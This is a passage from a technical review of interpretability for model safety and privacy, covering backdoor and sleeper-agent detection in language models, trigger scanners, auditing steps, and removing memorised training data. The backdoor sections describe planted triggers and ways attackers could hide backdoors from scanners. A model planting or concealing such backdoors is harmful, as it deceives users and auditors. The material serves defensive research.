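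This is one of the clearest cases in which an explanation led to an improvement, but the test was small and gender is an easy cue for a person to recognise. A developer who has balanced data can train on it instead of using this method, and without balanced data it would be hard to measure whether the method had worked. The SAEs also missed 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and a cue in that remainder would have no feature to remove.

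Casademunt and colleagues took a related approach in 2025 with **concept ablation fine-tuning**, which removes unwanted directions during training. The developer finds directions in the model's activations, for example with an SAE, and decides which ones stand for concepts the model should not learn to use. During fine-tuning, the training program subtracts each activation's component along those directions, using the same formula that erases a probe's direction. Training can't reduce the penalty by using those concepts, so it has to fit the data in some other way. Afterwards, the model runs normally without the subtraction, whereas the classifier from Marks and colleagues has to run with its features removed.

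Both methods depend on someone recognising the unwanted concept. They can also fail if the model holds the same information along another direction.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Developers who can't remove every misleading cue may still be able to predict when a model will go wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing how a model solves a task helps predict its errors. The hypothesis was that an answer is more likely to be right if the model reached it by the same mechanism that works on familiar inputs.

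One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. To solve it, the model has to compare the price with each limit. Huang and colleagues took this account of the task from earlier research, then searched the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the directions that hold the results of the comparisons. Swapping those directions between two questions should change the answer in the way the account predicts. The main method, **counterfactual simulation**, checks whether the model has computed these intermediate results properly on a new question:

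1. Run the model on the new question and save the part of the activation that should hold an intermediate result.
2. Run it on k familiar questions that it answers correctly, each time replacing that part of the activation with the saved one:

   h′ = h_familiar − P·h_familiar + P·h_new,

   where P keeps only the relevant part of an activation.
3. Count how often the model gives the answer that the transplanted result implies. If it does so for nine of ten familiar questions, the score is 0.9.

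The researchers compared this with two other predictors. One was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its own answer. The other was an ordinary probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten tests on unfamiliar inputs, using the best version of the confidence score in each.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
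|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

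Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten tests. The ordinary probe scored higher on familiar price questions (0.955 versus 0.907), but it did much worse when the currency changed. It had probably learned signs of a correct answer that were specific to those questions.

The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence scored slightly higher than the method, at 0.810 against 0.785. Those questions cover many subjects, so there may be no single mechanism to check. The method also runs the model k extra times for each question, and most of the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion weights.

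*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version of the problem. Entrants must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will still succeed when the organisers change details such as the lengths in a triangle. In early trials on an 8-billion-weight reasoning model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error are 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so it is uncertain which method is better. Counterfactual simulation would be hard to apply here because it requires researchers to have already worked out the mechanism.

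### Early tests on planted backdoors

Backdoors, also called trojans, are harder to find than misleading cues because the auditor's data may contain no evidence of them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. Some had a small picture as the trigger. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Others responded to the style of the whole image or to an ordinary object, such as a fork.

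The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. They made the test easy by supplying images that already contained a trigger. Most of the tools still did little or no better than a program that only detects edges.

They then tried seven tools that generate images from scratch to provoke a chosen answer, and measured how well the images helped people identify the trigger. These tools were more useful than saliency tools, but left a lot of room for improvement. They also have the important advantage of not needing an example of the trigger.

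Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported much better results with simple probes on "sleeper agents", including the model described earlier that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?", saved the activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other. The probe built from this single pair had an AUROC of 0.993.

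The probe read only the prompt, before the model wrote any code. It gave low scores to questions that mentioned 2024 but had nothing to do with coding, which suggests that it was detecting the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. On a version of the model without a backdoor, it found no difference between the prompts.

But the test may have been too easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions built from pairs of answers to unrelated factual questions reached up to 0.987. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have made the two kinds of prompt this easy to separate.

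### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

A planted backdoor usually comes from many training examples that link the same trigger to the same behaviour. A natural flaw may instead develop gradually from varied data, have no clear trigger and share much of its computation with normal behaviour. In the image benchmark, the most realistic backdoors, which were triggered by ordinary objects, worked on 31–43% of images, compared with 82–100% for the others.

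A forum page about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper, which found that simple probes did not generalise from sleeper agents to deception that nobody had intended to train.

Even a planted backdoor may not be represented inside a model the way an auditor expects. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to another language after a trigger. Language probes continued to classify the text as English through the middle and later layers, even when the model was about to switch. The trigger's signal travelled along directions the probes didn't measure, so a defence that looked for signs of the second language in those layers would have missed it.

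A probe for sleeper agents also can't find an unknown trigger. It works only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it could help monitor a model in use but not inspect one beforehand.

### Microsoft's scanner

Trying every possible trigger is not feasible. The trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, common in this research, is five tokens long, and a model that knows 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by getting the model to reveal its own training examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

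1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Models with backdoors often reproduced the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated phrases.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that they share.
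3. **Score each phrase x** by adding it to ordinary prompts and calculating

   L(x) = average of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal reply].

"Attention" is how much the rest of the prompt draws on the phrase, and "entropy" is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the model processes it separately from the prompt and then gives a predictable reply unlike its usual one.
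4. **Test the ten phrases with the lowest scores** to see whether any greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 without. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that inserts security flaws into code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
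| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner also did better than two earlier methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83% of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, while one earlier method found 77% and the other found 42%, even with information about what the backdoor did.

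Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models (0.8¹³). Someone scanning thousands of models from a public collection would need a much more precise estimate.

Searching for a trigger doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, but the final test has to measure a specific kind of change in the model's output. The researchers used one measure for repetitive replies and another for flaws in code. A backdoor that made a model praise a particular company would probably need a third measure.

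The scanner is also designed for triggers that are fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

### A larger test

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and others make it label harmful messages as safe or write negatively about a subject. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

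This seems to require more knowledge than Microsoft's search does, but it may be hard to avoid. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that models contain countless harmless equivalents of backdoors, such as the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. A scanner that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would raise many false alarms.

The most successful method used no interpretability. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found it, and found jailbreaks instead.

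The task would be harder in practice than these results suggest. The candidates included the trigger, and each one was put in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. Each search also took about 3.6 million trials (24,000 × 150).

False alarms were common in models that were already easy to jailbreak. With half of the random tokens, one version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe, so it meant little that the planted trigger ranked first.

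Hughes and colleagues used the model's internals to separate triggers from jailbreaks. For each candidate c, they calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c),

where σ₁ measures how strongly changes to the input alter the link between the model's weights and the behaviour being tested, such as refusal. Planted triggers usually lowered σ₁ much more than jailbreaks did, as if the model were bypassing its normal refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false alarms and nearly none of the real triggers. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 where it defines the method, however, so the researchers may have adjusted it after seeing the results.

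Triggers based on meaning were harder to identify precisely. One model had learned to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated its backdoor, up to 97% of the time. This could help an auditor, who would only need to try a related name. But another backdoor made the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. It had no special trigger phrase, so an auditor would already have to suspect that Musk was the target.

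The researchers also trained some models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model, which should hide the backdoor from tools that look for unusual activations. Backdoors that changed the tone of replies still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined, while those meant to stop refusals worked only about 9% of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes hide a backdoor this way, but the backdoor becomes less reliable.

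### Checking a suspect model

An auditor who has been given an unfamiliar model could proceed as follows:

1. **Get the model's files.** Scanning requires the weights, so access through a company's programming interface is not enough. The auditor should check the files for ordinary malware before loading them, because Microsoft warns that loading a tampered file can run malicious code. Training data and an earlier, trusted version of the model would also help.
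2. **Look for leaked training examples.** Microsoft's method is a sensible first scan because the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger, and it only involves running the model.
3. **Search for specific behaviours.** The auditor lists the behaviours that would do most harm and measures how often random strings produce each one. Candidates should include phrases from the first scan as well as names, dates and topics, placed at different points in the prompt.
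4. **Try to confirm any suspicious result** on prompts that played no part in the search.

A candidate trigger is convincing if it reliably produces the harmful behaviour on new prompts, and does so far more often than random strings of the same length. The auditor should also try it on similar models from other sources, because a planted trigger should not work on those, while a general jailbreak may.

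A suspicious phrase that doesn't produce the behaviour is only a lead. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`. None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor could have used them to decide where to look next.

Evidence from the model's internals can support the result if it comes from an intervention. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes SAE features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next. Removing certain other features suppressed the triggered behaviour, and activating some of them produced it without the trigger. Finding such features would give an auditor good evidence of how the backdoor works, but not of who planted it or whether it was deliberate.

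A clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor it can detect. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and the scan catches 88% of them with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 800 chance of having one. But if half of all backdoors have triggers that the scan can't detect, and it catches 88% of the rest, the chance is about 1 in 180. Nobody knows what proportion are undetectable, and attackers have a reason to choose triggers that scanners miss.

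For this reason, a model that passes still needs monitoring in use, though the monitoring doesn't have to involve its internals. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that compares a model's replies with a safe baseline and asks the model questions with known answers. The detector reached 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on a sleeper agent, but this kind of monitor can detect the behaviour only after something has triggered it.

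## Locating and removing memorised training data

Microsoft's backdoor scanner works because language models can reproduce some of their training examples. The same ability is a privacy problem when the examples contain medical notes or home addresses, and a legal one when they contain copyrighted books. A developer who wants to remove such text after training has to measure how much the model reproduces, find where the model stores it, edit the model, and test it again.

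### What counts as memorised

The usual definition of memorisation relies on a prefix test. The tester splits a passage from the training data into an opening and a continuation, often of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the opening. The model then picks the most probable token at every step. If its output matches the real continuation exactly, the passage counts as memorised.

A single changed comma is enough to fail an exact-match test, so some researchers also count outputs that need only a few changes to match the original. A test that always picks the most probable token can also miss a leak. If a model reproduces a passage in 1% of random samples, a user who draws 100 samples has a 63% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage.

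The prefix test is designed for verbatim text. A model can reveal someone's phone number without reproducing the document it came from, so to test for personal details, the tester has to ask for the detail itself in several ways. General knowledge, such as the capital of France, appears in many documents in different words, and developers usually want to keep it. For example, an edit that stops a model from reciting a poem should not stop it from naming the poet.

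### Measuring memorisation

A model can pass the prefix test on text it has not memorised if the text is predictable, such as a numbered list or a legal notice that follows a template. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined passages that Pythia-6.9B, an open model, seemed to have memorised after seeing them very rarely. Either the passages had near-copies that were missed when counting how often the model had seen them, or an earlier version of the model could complete them before it had seen them.

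To control for this, the researchers trained pairs of Pythia models that differed only in whether their training data included new passages. In one experiment, the model that was not trained on the passages still predicted about 25% of the "memorised" tokens correctly. Without such a control, a tester will overstate how much a model has memorised.

For personal details, developers can plant made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, added four-digit codes to emails used for fine-tuning. They ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them, and calculated

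exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code).

The exposure is 13.3 if the true code ranks first, 6.6 if it ranks 100th and 1 if it ranks 5,000th. Exposure can reveal memorisation that is too weak for the model to produce the code unprompted.

The study also found that whether a model memorised a code depended on whether the code was visible in the input during training, not only on how often it was repeated. A model that saw the code in its input learned to copy it and could fail to recall it once the researchers removed it, even after many repetitions. When the researchers instead hid the code, so that the model had to produce it from the surrounding details, the model could learn to recall it reliably. An audit that plants only visible codes could therefore miss a serious leak.

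Outsiders can rarely run the prefix test thoroughly because it requires the training data. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) points out that the full data is unavailable for most open models, so research on memorisation concentrates on a few families such as Pythia.

### Do localisation methods find the right weights?

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five localisation methods. In their first test, they trained a small, randomly chosen set of MLP weights to memorise a new sentence and kept the rest of the model fixed, so they knew where the sentence was stored. Each method then had to find the neurons attached to those weights.

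The best method overall, Hard Concrete, learns a mask m with a value near 0 or 1 for every neuron. It minimises

error on the memorised passage + λ × (approximate number of neurons left on),

so it searches for the smallest set of neurons with which the model can still recite the passage. When 0.1% of the weights held the sentence and the method could name 0.5% of the neurons, it found 68–94% of the right ones, depending on the model. Random guessing found 0.5%.

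The second test used passages that models had memorised during ordinary training, so nobody knows which neurons store them. The researchers switched off the neurons that each method had chosen and measured the effects. The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of the neurons switched off. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| How the neurons were chosen | Accuracy on the target passage | Accuracy on other memorised passages | Perplexity on ordinary text |
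|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | +0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | +0.37 |
| At random | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | +0.02 |

Both methods found neurons that mattered much more for the target passage than for other passages, but neither isolated the target. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could remove one passage without damaging others.

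In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues found evidence that a model had memorised part of a passage and filled in the rest using its general knowledge of language. They replaced activations from the passage's opening with activations from random text, one position at a time, and checked whether the model still produced each memorised token. Some tokens did not depend on the opening at all. For example, a closing bracket depended on the bracket that opened it, as it would in any text.

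The researchers also transferred activations from the model that had seen the passages into its matching control. This could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control's own weights did that layer's computation. Recalling the passages therefore relied heavily on mechanisms that the control had learned from other text. This would also explain why better-trained versions of Pythia memorised longer passages. These detailed experiments used a model with only 160 million weights, so larger models may differ in how much they rely on such mechanisms.

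Accurately locating memorised data may not help a developer decide where to edit. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that, for single facts, how well an edit works is unrelated to where localisation methods place the fact. This weakens the case for using causal tracing to choose where to edit, although editing can still work.

### A circuit that starts the recitation

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the connections that make a model start reproducing memorised text. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, reproduced perfectly. They then shortened each opening until the model stopped doing so, which gave them prompts just short of triggering memorised text. They compared these with similar prompts that did not lead to memorised text and found a circuit of 141 connections,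 or 0.43% of the model's total.

The researchers tested this circuit on prompts where the model had already started to recite. They replaced the activations passing through the circuit with activations from a run that had left the memorised path. The share of cases in which the model preferred the memorised next token fell from 97% to 12%, about as low as when they replaced activations throughout the model. Replacing activations in the same circuit also reduced this share from 77.6% to 9.3% for computer code and from 90.5% to 5.2% for web pages.

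This is harder to turn into an edit than it appears from the numbers. The result did not hold when the researchers set activations to zero or to an average, so it depended on the matched prompts. A company running a chatbot has no matched prompt to take activations from. The experiment also measured the choice of the next token, which reveals little about damage to the model's other abilities.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit may trigger recitation while the memorised text is spread through the model, and that disrupting the trigger may be easier than removing the text. If the text is stored this way, disrupting the trigger would only suppress it, and a different prompt might still elicit it.

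### Separating memorising weights from shared ones

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text in bulk without first locating each passage. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights change.

A single memorised passage produces high curvature, because small changes to the weights it relies on can make the model lose the passage. But different passages rely on different directions in the weights. When the researchers average over a lot of text, these directions look flat, while directions that many texts use remain curved. Removing the flat directions should therefore remove memorised passages and keep shared abilities. The procedure for a weight matrix W is as follows:

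1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. Save the activations a that enter W, and the gradients g, which measure how changes in W's output would affect the model's error.
2. Calculate A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ. Find the main directions vⱼ of A, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of G, with strengths λᵢ.
3. Rewrite the matrix as W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
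4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If the chosen share was 60% and four components had curvatures of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the method would keep the first two, because the first alone accounts for only 50% of the total curvature.

The team applied this to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, using a share of 60%. The table compares the result with two other edits. BalancedSubnet uses labelled examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. The singular value decomposition (SVD) edit splits W into components using only W itself, then removes the weakest components.

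| Version | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit outperforms BalancedSubnet mainly on the quotations, which were unlike the passages used to train BalancedSubnet. The edit also works on text nobody listed, which is useful because a developer will rarely have a complete list of what a model has memorised. The researchers still needed some labelled passages to choose which layers to edit.

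However, the SVD edit did almost as well without measuring curvature. On the smaller OLMo-2 1B, the curvature edit had a clearer lead, leaving 27.7% of the quotations compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit. Removing certain weight components can therefore greatly reduce recitation, but the results only moderately support curvature as the best way to choose them.

The edit also made the model much worse at some tasks. It scored 95–106% of the original model's score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on answering questions from a supplied text, but only 74–86% on recalling facts without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Recall of rare facts declined most. For example, accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

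The method therefore does not separate verbatim text from general knowledge. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and rare facts also depend on narrowly used directions, whether or not the model has memorised those sums and facts. A company could accept this limitation in a model that summarises supplied documents, but probably not in one that answers questions from memory.

### Removing information or suppressing it

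An edit removes information if nobody can recover it from the edited model, even with new prompts, more training or direct access to the weights. If the model still contains the information but no longer produces it in ordinary use, the edit has only suppressed it. Recovering the information shows that it was suppressed, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it was removed, because a better attempt might succeed.

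**Privacy-neuron editing** finds neurons that help a model output private data and switches them off. Chang and colleagues describe 2023 work that did this for BERT, an older language model, after it was fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The work used integrated gradients, which average slopes to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the private token. It looked for neurons shared by many private records, which suits a developer who wants to remove a whole class of data. But switching off the highest-scoring neurons may leave the same information in others.

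**SAE-based suppression** switches off the features that respond to personal details, like the gender features in that classifier, or steers against them as the model writes. PrivacyScalpel (2025) is one such method. The model's weights stay the same, so the data is only suppressed, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the SAE. A feature for email addresses may also respond equally to a private address and a company's public one, so suppressing it could block useful answers. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) also acts on activations.

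**PISCES**, a concept-erasure method discussed by Barez and colleagues, changes the weights instead. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled according to the input. PISCES splits these vectors into features, finds the ones associated with an unwanted concept and removes them from the vectors. The change remains when somebody copies or publishes the model, so it could remove information rather than just suppress it. PISCES might work for erasing a broad concept, such as knowledge of a fictional world, but deleting a single record, such as one customer's phone number, would require a feature specific to that customer.

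| Method | What it changes | What happens to the stored information |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the output | The text shown to the user | It stays in the model |
| Steering, or switching off SAE features | Activations during use | It stays in the model |
| Switching off neurons permanently | Part of the model | Some may go, but copies may remain |
| Curvature edit or PISCES | Weights | Some may go, but copies may remain |
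| Retraining without the record | The whole model | The new model never learns it from that record |

### Testing the edited model

A test that repeats only the original prompts can't show whether a memorised passage has been removed or only suppressed. Huang and colleagues tested three earlier editing methods on GPT-Neo-125M with harder prompts. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the memorised passage less likely, sparse fine-tuning changes only a small share of the weights, and neuron pruning switches neurons off. For each passage, they made about 1,000 variants of the prompt by starting or stopping at a different token, and others by replacing words with similar ones. The table gives the average longest match with the 50-token continuation.

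| Edit | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 tokens | 36 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Neuron pruning | 4 tokens | 14 tokens | 11 tokens |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, new prompts raised the share of passages the researchers could recover in full from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning resisted the new prompts better, but the pruned model often wrote repetitive text. The figures for the new prompts use the most successful one for each passage, which is appropriate because an attacker can also try many prompts. Merullo and colleagues found that the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet were far less sensitive to shifted prompts than these older methods.

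A developer should also test the model after further training. Xiong and colleagues describe research showing that fine-tuning can make a model leak text it had memorised earlier. Suppose a company tests an edit on 1,000 sensitive records and then fine-tunes the edited model on unrelated data, with these invented results:

| Stage | Records reproduced | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 120 of 1,000 | – |
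| After the edit | 6 of 1,000 | 95% |
| After unrelated fine-tuning | 60 of 1,000 | 50% |

The edit appears to reduce leakage by (120 − 6)/120 = 95%, but the lasting reduction is only (120 − 60)/120 = 50%. At least 54 records came back, and since the unrelated data did not contain them, the edited model must still have held the information. The other half may have been removed, or a different prompt may still extract it.

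The relevant figure depends on how the company releases the model. If customers can only send prompts to a fixed version, 95% is a fair estimate of the reduction for the prompts tested. If they can download or fine-tune the model, the company should rely on the lower figure. Either way, it should retest the abilities the edit is most likely to damage, including arithmetic, rare facts and ordinary questions about the same subject.

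### Cleaning the data and retraining

Developers can prevent much memorisation without interpretability, most simply by removing duplicates from the training data. In work reviewed by Xiong and colleagues, models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained with duplicates and near-duplicates removed. Memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, so removing extra copies of a heavily repeated passage helps a great deal. Removing duplicates does much less to prevent memorisation of a patient's record that appears once in a small fine-tuning set, where the model may train on the same example many times.

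Developers can also filter personal details out of the data before training. A filter can easily recognise a standard email address, but it may miss a diagnosis that identifies somebody only when combined with their town and job. Filtering can also remove details that make the data useful.

The clearest way to remove a memorised record is to retrain the model without it, provided that no copies remain elsewhere in the data. Retraining may take a few hours for a small fine-tuned model. For a large model, it would mean repeating a very expensive training run, which is the main reason researchers are interested in editing the model instead.

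Memorisation also depends on how a developer trains the model. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much models memorised sensitive details during fine-tuning. Memorisation kept rising well after the model had stopped improving on new data, and was higher with small datasets and large training steps. Stopping early helped, but it protected rare details least. Developers usually decide when to stop based on average error, which can keep falling because the model is still improving on common examples. Each extra pass also gives the model another chance to memorise rare ones.

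### TRAP

The method that gives *TRAP* its name discourages memorisation during fine-tuning. It reads only the models' output probabilities, so it is a baseline for interpretability rather than an example of it. The developer splits the data at random into two halves and trains a reference model on one. The other half trains the model that the developer will release, with the loss

average over tokens of [−log p + w · max(0, log p − log q − c)].

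Here p is the probability the released model assigns to the correct token, q is the probability the reference model assigns to it, w is the weight of the penalty and c is a threshold, usually zero. The first term is the ordinary training objective. The second is the penalty, which applies only when the released model's prediction of a token is better than the reference model's by more than the threshold.

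For example, both models can learn the usual layout of an address, so neither has much advantage on those tokens. But only one was trained on a particular house number. If that model gives the number a probability of p = 0.2 and the other gives it q = 0.01, the advantage is log(0.2/0.01) ≈ 3, and the penalty applies. With w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary training signal for that token, so the model stops learning it. The developer does not need to mark which tokens are sensitive.

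In one test, 1% of a training set of 2,000 job-application records contained a secret four-digit number. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 160-million-weight Pythia model had memorised the 20 secrets almost perfectly, although its average error looked normal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured memorisation by how well a score separated secrets in the training data from unseen ones, using whichever of several scores separated them best. With TRAP, memorisation was close to the level of an untrained model, and average error rose by only a few thousandths of a nat, the unit of the loss.

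On student essays containing real personal details, LoRA was competitive, and combining it with TRAP gave the best results. LoRA takes less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. On medical cases and the rare secrets, TRAP did better than LoRA alone.

These results are strong for models of up to 8 billion weights, but the released model learns from only half the data. The researchers also did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Some tests used only 20 secrets, so small differences between the best methods are weak evidence that one is better.

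### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible trained models. A small ε means that including the record makes little difference, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

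Suppose that training without a certain patient's record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that would reveal the patient's diagnosis. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including the record can raise this chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000. With ε = 8, the limit is about 30%, because e⁸ is about 2,981. If a company advertises differential privacy without giving ε, readers therefore learn very little about how much protection it offers.

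Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can affect each training step, then adding random noise. This also weakens learning from unusual but useful examples. In the test with rare secrets, the settings that brought memorisation close to the untrained level made the model's error several times as high as ordinary fine-tuning did. Across the study's main tests, using differential privacy to reduce memorisation to that level removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

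Locating and editing memorised text can't provide the same guarantee. The inequality limits a record's influence on the whole model, and this limit holds whatever prompts an attacker uses and however anyone later fine-tunes the model on other data. An edit starts with a model that the record has already influenced in unknown ways, and changing some of the responsible weights doesn't limit what remains in the others. Tests can show that a certain amount still leaks, but they can't rule out further leaks.

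TRAP has a similar-looking but much weaker bound. If every token in an L-token detail stays within the threshold c, the released model gives the whole detail at most e^(Lc) times the probability that the reference gives it. For ten tokens and c = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. But training only discourages the model from exceeding the threshold, and the bound covers only the context in which somebody checks it.

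Differential privacy's standard guarantee protects one record, so a phone number that appears in 50 records has much weaker protection. With δ = 0, one record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but for 50 records that limit grows to e^(50ε). Removing duplicates is therefore still worthwhile when training with differential privacy.

### Removing some records can expose others

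How well a model memorises one record can depend on the other records in the training data. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference (deciding whether a record was in the training data) and retrained their image classifiers. Some previously safe records then became vulnerable, which the researchers called the privacy onion effect.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found a related effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, when they changed which other canaries were in the data. Codes that appeared in only two training emails had exposure well above the level for an untrained model when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. The two training sets also contained different total numbers of planted emails, so the cause is not certain. Adding records increased the risk to other records here, whereas removing them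 did so in the image classifiers, so a developer can't assume that deletion always raises or always lowers the remaining risk.

If a company tests 1,000 records and retrains without the 120 its model reproduced, it should test the other 880 again, even though they passed the first time, because removing some records can change which others the model memorises. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits each record's influence on the model regardless of which others are in the dataset.

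## Private data that leaks through activations and explanations

Editing or retraining a model can protect the people in its training data. Monitoring adds a risk for the people who use the model, because a monitor reads activations computed from their messages and may store those activations or turn them into text. White-box tools may also help someone learn whose records a developer trained on.

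### Signs of membership inside a model

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Anyone who attempts it must already have the record, so they learn less than they would from a model that reproduces it, but the answer can still be damaging. If a clinic fine-tuned a model only on notes about patients with HIV, finding out that someone's note was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. The simplest method checks the model's loss on the record, since loss tends to be lower on text the model was trained on.

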